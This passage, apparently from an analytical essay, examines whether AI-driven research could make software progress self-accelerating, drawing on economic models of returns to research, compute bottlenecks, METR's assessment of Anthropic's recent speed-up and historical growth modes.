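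Later researchers have gone furthest with the first two steps. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of elasticities, so sceptics and believers can disagree about the value of a number. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, comes closest to a modern version of k. His "recursive reproduction number" is χ·a/σ, where a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, human review and the training of the next system, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes.

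Suppose a small gain could raise research productivity by 8 per cent, half of that increase survives, and further progress becomes 5 per cent harder. The number is then 0.5 × 8/5 = 0.8, and the effect of any one breakthrough fades over later rounds. If three-quarters of it survives, the number is 1.2 and the effect grows. Hiring more people or buying more chips doesn't change the number in the basic model, because it speeds up the gains and the rise in difficulty equally. A company could therefore make rapid progress with a number below 1, or have a number above 1 for some time before anyone noticed.

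Delays also slow growth in the model, as late neutrons did for Fermi. If the number is 1.2 and each improvement takes six months to produce a working successor, the effect of a breakthrough takes at least 23 months to double, no matter how much research the company does. The number also falls below 1 again if the remaining improvements become too hard to find, so a period of self-amplifying progress can end long before AI reaches any physical limit.

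Burtsev chose the values in his simulations to illustrate these possibilities, and did not fit them to history as Yudkowsky's third step would require. Researchers can now test how well AI agents write code, run experiments and reproduce published results, but they have not yet measured how much improving those skills speeds up development of the next system, which is what a and χ describe.

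## When better software is enough to speed itself up

Economists can estimate the strength of the loop without measuring what each new skill contributes. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown, then ask what would happen if the software supplied that effort itself. If the loop is strong enough with a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms alone would cause a software intelligence explosion.

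### From researchers to copies

The calculation starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency, and the left side is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β is 0.25 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 16 per cent.

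So a fixed staff makes slower and slower percentage progress. For A to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If r is 1.5, efficiency doubles one and a half times whenever research effort doubles. Economists count effort as all the work done so far, because hiring twice as many people doesn't immediately double the technology.

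Now let AI systems replace the researchers. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so the labour force is compute times efficiency, L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more copies, and divides it by 2^β, because the next idea is harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r is above 1. This is the equation from the start of this subject, with a equal to 1+λ−β. (Ord uses the letter r for that whole exponent. His threshold is also 1, but his figures and the ones below are not comparable.)

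Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later one takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ − β | First four doublings, in months | Ratio of each to the last | Years to a 1,000-fold gain | Years to a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| −0.2 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | 1.15 | 20 | 101 |

In the top row the endless series of doublings adds up to about 93 months. In the bottom row it never ends.

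r determines whether progress speeds up, and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, r is 3. Both cases would follow the top row because the gap is 0.2 in each.

The substitution L = C·A treats better software as more copies of the same researcher. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and regards it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of gain. In its model, better technology lets a given number of chips do more research and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so adding copies to the automated tasks helps less and less while people are still working through the rest. For progress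 to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking too.

### What the records give for r

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured falling research productivity in fields from farming to computer chips. For the whole American economy, they used total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Assuming no duplicated effort (λ = 1), they found that β was about 3.1, so r was about 0.32, meaning that research effort had to double about three times for productivity to double once. If AI software were like that, the progress made by automated researchers would slow down almost at once.

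For chips, r was much higher. The eighteen-fold rise in research effort is about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled more than 21 times over the same period, so r was about 5.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, re-examined the data on American productivity and got a similar r, about 0.25. They also found that researcher numbers and productivity had risen almost in step since 1948, which makes it very hard to tell λ from β. For that purpose, 67 years of data gave them about as much information as three independent observations. They couldn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the researchers in the data had no effect on productivity. The best-known estimate of r is therefore shaky, although few people would conclude that research does nothing.

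Erdil and colleagues then looked at software, where their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change and publish the results. They worked out how much less computing Stockfish needed over the years to play equally well, and compared this with the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At those values, each doubling of efficiency in an automated loop would take about 6 per cent longer than the last.

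For four other kinds of software, they had only one average rate of improvement each, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in the field.

| Kind of software | Efficiency doubled every | r, middle estimate | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Learning by trial and error | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solving logical formulas | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
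| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four middle estimates are above 1, but only one has an interval that excludes values below 1. That estimate is also the least reliable, because its two-year doubling time combines the usual pace of Moore's law with a remark in another paper that algorithms for logical formulas had improved at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues call all these conclusions tentative, and they could not check whether Jones's equation fits such thin data.

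In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give the most optimistic reading of this kind of evidence. They expect progress to jump soon after AI can do all the research, because companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. To find out whether progress would then keep accelerating, they compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers, and found that software had probably improved faster. In their model, AI could become dramatically more advanced within months without any additional chips.

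Dividing one growth rate by another gives a quick estimate of r, but the estimate can be badly wrong. For Stockfish it is 2.4, almost three times the figure from the full data and on the other side of the threshold.

### How large and how quick

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) adjusted the estimate for image recognition step by step to fit AI systems improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. They count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many copies of the AI.

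| Adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Up: more efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Up: developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Down: compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Down: no larger scale of hardware offers fresh easy gains | 1.7 |
| Down: returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

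The final figure is just above the threshold, and every step in the calculation involves some guesswork. The upward adjustments nearly triple the starting figure, and the downward ones then cut the result by 70 per cent. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60 per cent.

In one scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour grows 900-fold, but software progress speeds up only about 8-fold on the middle estimate, with a range from 2 to 32. The gain is smaller because the copies duplicate each other's work and have no more chips for experiments than the people had. The range is partly guesswork. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a tenfold speed-up when asked directly, and a 28-fold one when asked to add up its sources.

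Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far software could improve before reaching a limit. They guess that training the first such system would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, and that the best possible method would be between 10,000 and 10 billion times more efficient than the brain. After allowing for uncertainty in the first figure, they estimate that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten. No record of software progress covers anything like that range, and the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is just under three factors of ten.

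They ran the model many times with values from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress at the recent pace in under one year. In about 20 per cent, it made more than ten years' worth.

Most of that speed comes from the jump when AI takes over the research, and little comes from the feedback. In the model, r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings. By then, with the middle values, the feedback has sped up progress by less than a fifth since the jump. Progress slows from there, though for some time it is still much faster than today. Even if sceptics are right that r is no higher than about 1, several years of progress could therefore still happen in one year. A runaway would need r to stay well above 1 for a long time.

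### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Research on AI uses chips as well as researchers, but Jones's equation counts only the researchers. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose that thinking and experimental compute count equally and both start at 1, and that AI then multiplies the amount of thinking while compute stays at 1.

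| σ | Research effort with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, no matter how many brilliant researchers there are. The ceiling is twice the starting effort if σ is 0.5, and 16 times if σ is 0.8.

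Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by thinking's share of research effort has to exceed β. If thinking and compute have equal shares, this doubles the r needed for an explosion. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion too.

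Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that decade researchers' wages rose and computing became much cheaper. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, they could presumably swap one for the other easily. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ this way at 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion.

They then assumed instead that the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of a company's best model, because many ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking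 achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two estimates differ widely, and the data can't show which is right. There are 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu report similar results from several checks, including one that uses only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold.

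The lower estimate has a worse problem. Lacking figures for experimental compute, Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company's experiments always used a third as much compute as its training. This makes the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. In the 2024 OpenAI figures cited earlier, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, so even the ratio is in doubt.

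The leading companies' hiring is also a reason to doubt that σ is zero. They doubled or tripled their staff every year, which would have been a waste of money if the number of large experiments was constant and extra thinking was useless without more of them. It seems more likely that good researchers get more out of each experiment. AI systems might do this even better, by catching bugs before a run starts or by predicting from a small test how a large model will behave. In Whitfill and Wu's model, skill at such predictions could change the condition for an explosion only if it keeps improving.

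A σ of 1 is the usual compromise, and Davidson and Houlden assume it. Even then, an estimate that counts only staff overstates their contribution, because experimental compute grew at the same time and produced some of the progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* corrects for this with rough figures for a leading company, giving compute about two-thirds of the weight in research. That cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1.

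Davidson and Houlden's correction was much smaller, from 4 to 3, because they think growing compute has not led to more of the large experiments that matter most. Using the threefold cut in their calculation instead would lower their final figure from 1.2 to about 0.5. Their forecast of acceleration therefore depends heavily on which experiments researchers need. The post proposes testing this directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much less those with smaller budgets achieve. AI companies could run such a trial at any time.

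### Algorithms that need scale

The measured rate of software progress may depend on growing compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain piece by piece. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested made these models less than ten times more efficient.

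Scale explained most of the difference. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind today's language models and replaced an older kind of network called the LSTM. In the experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute developers used in 2023 gave an advantage of about 350-fold. Developers later learned to divide compute better between larger models and more data, which added another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Together, these two changes made up 88 per cent (on a logarithmic scale) of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for.

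This weakens the case for an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so some of the apparently steady flow of discoveries may have been old discoveries producing larger gains as models grew. Without additional chips, gains of this kind would stop. New ideas would also be harder to recognize, because an algorithm that helps only in enormous models looks unimpressive in a small test.

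A fixed stock of chips could still be very large, though. A company that automated its research would already have enough compute to use every algorithm that works at its current scale, including any that nobody had found yet. But it would lose the new easy gains that each increase in scale seems to bring. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this when they lowered r from 3 to 1.7. They relied on an OpenAI study that measured progress at a fixed level of image recognition performance, where efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9.

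The 350-fold figure is also a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, while leading models have many billions. Scale also doesn't explain all the gains, since small models have evidently kept improving quickly without it. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and the time needed to match it has fallen 700-fold since 2019, far more than the later changes in these experiments would produce. Much of the remaining speedup presumably came from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and from work after 2023, where their study stops.

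### Waiting for models to train

A leading model can take months to train. If software began doubling every few weeks, each new model would be out of date before it was finished.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten training. If a method halves the computation a model needs, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson and Houlden include this in their model by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of efficiency each time.

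In the worked example with λ − β at 0.2, the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings of efficiency. Shortening training runs raises that to six, so each doubling of efficiency takes 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.87, and the series ends after 110 months instead of 93. The delay is modest, and Davidson and Houlden's forecasts hardly changed when they included it. Training runs can't keep getting shorter for ever, but a company could cut a three-month run to a day with only six or seven doublings, and by then progress would be far faster than anything AI research has seen.

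## Whether AI progress now sustains itself

AI can speed up a company's progress by making its researchers more productive. That speed-up is self-sustaining only if progress would keep getting faster without additional chips or staff. By late 2026 there was good evidence that one leading company had sped up. Economists have tried two quite different ways of determining whether that speed-up could sustain itself.

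### Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled

From August to October 2026, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal survey results, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

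The main figure METR could publish is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the last year's progress would have taken about two years. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

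METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The caution is reasonable, because AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that scores on three of four measures rose two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, than among earlier models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. At about the same time as reasoning models appeared, developers had also begun to use more compute to run models and to train them more by trial and error.

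Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect than METR measured. Those using its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticized the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey and noted that people find it hard to judge such gains accurately.

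Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast. If AI made 55 per cent of research work 12 times faster and left the rest as it was, the whole job would take about half as long. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet contribute much on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

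METR gave reasons to doubt its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public report and removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies a roadmap. The published scores are a fair reason to believe that Anthropic has sped up, but readers have to trust METR on how much of that is due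 to AI.

### What the companies say about themselves

Anthropic's published risk report for August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company thought it plausible, in the confidential version, that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

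On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers speed-ups the company expects as well as those it has observed. Anthropic said it was relying on its forecasts for future models and its general pace, rather than on evidence from current models. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence of present acceleration than it sounds.

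In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment. Yet The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview published on 29 November.

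These statements can be reconciled. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to maintain its pace, and AI may now be supplying much of the extra effort. AI would then be responsible for a large part of the gains even though progress was no faster than before. Another possible explanation is that Google DeepMind's index measures different abilities from Anthropic's.

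### Fifteen per cent a point

To know whether a speed-up feeds itself, one has to follow a gain all the way round the loop. Cunningham and colleagues do this by multiplying three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. The return to research is the r described earlier, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Efficiency has been tripling every year, and research staff and compute have been growing at roughly the same rate, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

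They take the last quantity from Epoch's index, on which a model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score as much as doubling compute.

They had almost no evidence for how much each extra point adds to research effort, so they worked out how much it would have to add for progress to sustain itself. The answer is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. If efficiency doubles, the next model scores 4.5 points higher. If each point adds 0.154 to the natural logarithm of research effort, 4.5 points add 0.69, which doubles research effort. That is just enough for the next doubling of efficiency to take no longer than the last. If each point adds more, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research about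 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual productivity gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain. If the gain compounded evenly over the 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

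The average of 9 per cent per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure very likely overstates the gain, and speeding up staff raises research output by a smaller factor because research also needs chips. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If AI had added nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, each of those last eight would have been worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the value of a point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

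The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table changes only that rate, using estimates they collected, and keeps their other figures.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models, initial training) | 0.37 | 42 per cent |
| 2.5-fold (leading models, initial training) | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
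| 3-fold (the figure they used) | 1 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold (all stages, highest estimate) | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

With the highest estimate, even 9 per cent a point would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their calculation because they think the share is still small, but it will matter more as companies run more agents.

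The newer Anthropic surveys don't settle the question either. Staff said their productivity had doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model a few months later. On these figures, that doubling would reach the threshold only if the two models were at most about 4.5 points apart and research as a whole had sped up as much as staff thought their own work had.

### Two conditions at once

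Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, takes a different approach in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, described earlier, a software intelligence explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to take over more of the research that only people can now do. He expresses each condition as a return, much like r, and both returns must be above 1.

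He estimates that the computation needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 by 0.86, gives an efficiency return of 1.07, so each doubling of research effort makes AI slightly more than twice as efficient.

The capability return is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, or grown almost sevenfold a year. About 46 per cent of that growth came from better software and the rest from more compute. He leaves out the compute share because he wants to know what would happen on a fixed stock of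 chips.

He then uses the times that people took on METR's tasks to estimate how much research work consists of long tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, better software alone would cut the share that only people can do by about two-thirds every year. The capability return also depends on how easily one research task can substitute for another, and with a middling value for this he gets 3.45. Each doubling of research effort would then raise the limit that human work places on research about 11-fold.

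All of these inputs are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates.

| Return | Main estimate | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Both in the same simulation | – | – | 49 per cent |

Tadepalli warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His more robust finding is that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, since its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. Even his main estimate is so slightly above the threshold that cutting the efficiency return by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion in his model.

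Most of the uncertainty about efficiency comes from the four estimates he averaged. The one he gave half the weight is based on the falling price of using AI models, and implies that efficiency improves about 3.2-fold a year. Two others, from the training of language and image-recognition models, give 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold. The last gives only 1.1-fold, because it excludes every improvement whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. The highest estimate alone would give a return of 1.36, and the lowest would give 0.1. No other input matters nearly as much. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest did.

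The estimate of the capability return is less reliable than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind it took people longer than four hours, and those 15 determine how quickly the remaining human work shrinks as horizons lengthen. Using every task longer than one hour lowers the return to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also much tidier than most research, with clear goals and automatic scoring.

AI does worse on whole research projects, as Epoch's staff found when they graded its work by their own standards. In the "shadow evaluations" of 2026, AI agents wrote two papers on subjects people had already studied, and the original authors rejected both. Two papers are a tiny sample, but a long time horizon on well-defined tasks evidently doesn't guarantee publishable research. If the human share shrinks more slowly than the time horizon implies, the capability return could fall below 1 too.

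### Why the two estimates differ

The disagreement is not mainly about how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1 and Tadepalli puts the efficiency return at 1.07, and neither dataset is precise enough to distinguish the two.

Cunningham and colleagues differ from Tadepalli partly in their evidence about what AI adds to research. They try to measure the effect of better AI directly, without assuming much about how that effect arises, so their answer depends heavily on what staff say about their own productivity. Tadepalli avoids the surveys by estimating the effect from efficiency, time horizons and a theory of how research tasks fit together, so his answer depends on that theory being right.

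The estimates also describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI took over more of the research. Suppose people supply 80 units of research labour and AI supplies 20. Doubling AI's efficiency then raises total labour by 20 per cent. Once AI supplies 80 units and people 20, the same doubling raises the total by 80 per cent, provided the human tasks have not become a bottleneck. The two results are therefore compatible, because the loop could be too weak today and become strong enough later.

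The two models also treat chips differently. Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as part of research effort, so a shortage of it can weaken the feedback loop in their model. Tadepalli includes only the compute that runs the AI researchers, and he says his model can't show whether a shortage of compute for experiments or training would prevent an explosion. Leaving out that compute makes his result more favourable to an explosion.

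Neither calculation includes the revenue and investment that better AI brings in, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this spending can also create a feedback loop. Anthropic and its rivals could therefore keep accelerating for some time, even if their software loop would fade with a fixed stock of chips.

### The case that the loop is weak

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and technologist who is usually optimistic about new technology, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He bases his main chart on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures of 15 and 9 per cent imply that the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself.

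By their formula, if the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, as Naam estimates, the 16-point improvement in Claude raised research productivity by only about 30 to 60 per cent, not fourfold. That is near the low end of a METR survey from early 2026, in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. So Naam's conclusion is reasonable for someone who gives little weight to what Anthropic's staff say about themselves.

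METR's finding counts against part of Naam's case. In September he argued that the data showed no sign of runaway acceleration. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models have since shown progress speeding up, although a doubling is far from runaway acceleration. Naam had acknowledged that he might be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

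But a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If AI had doubled research productivity over those 16 points, each point would have been worth a little over 4 per cent, and by the formula the loop would still be about three and a half times too weak to sustain itself. Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, progress there could slow if the company stopped adding chips and staff. It has never stopped, so nobody has observed what would happen. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it did not observe progress with compute held constant.

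Naam also suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace, which would fit Google DeepMind's steady index. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more duplicated effort as companies add agents. If so, the return on each new generation of AI would shrink as the automated workforce grew.

Some observers expect the loop to strengthen so quickly that today's average will not matter. Mowshowitz reports Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Even if Todd is right about automation, a return to research of about 1 would leave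 the outcome after that close to a coin toss.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomized trial to measure the missing number, which is how much more productive people become with a more capable model. Anthropic, for instance, could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress with the same compute. If the models were 4.5 points apart, the newer one would have to make research about twice as productive for the loop to sustain itself.

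## Can economic growth explode?

If AI software improved itself at an accelerating rate, the rest of the economy would not automatically follow. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, such as improving training code, from the "broad" ones that most businesses need, and AI could rapidly get better at research on itself while economic output barely changed. For output to explode, the feedback has to run through the whole economy. Something like this happened for thousands of years through population growth.

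### Population, ideas and growth modes

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used two assumptions to explain why growth sped up over most of history. The first is that each person has some chance of finding a useful idea that everyone else can copy, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second is that until recently most people lived near subsistence, so better technology increased the population rather than average income. The population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, as in the earlier growth equation with a = 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

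Kremer found that from prehistory until the 1960s, population generally grew faster as it got larger. He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the largest region, Eurasia and Africa, had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia, as his theory predicts.

World output accelerated too. By the rough figures in *Hyperbolic growth*, its first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years. The loop had broken because people used their new wealth to live better and have fewer children. McDonald, in *The scary, scary singularity*, dates the peak of population growth to 1963.

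Hanson based his outside view of growth on the same history, which he read as a few long periods of steady growth with rare jumps between them. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it came to dominate | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
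| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The doubling time for industry is shorter than the 15 years the economy actually took to double, because in this fit the change from farming to industry was slow and still going on. The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 145 times faster than the farming economy. If the growth rate rose by a similar factor again, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

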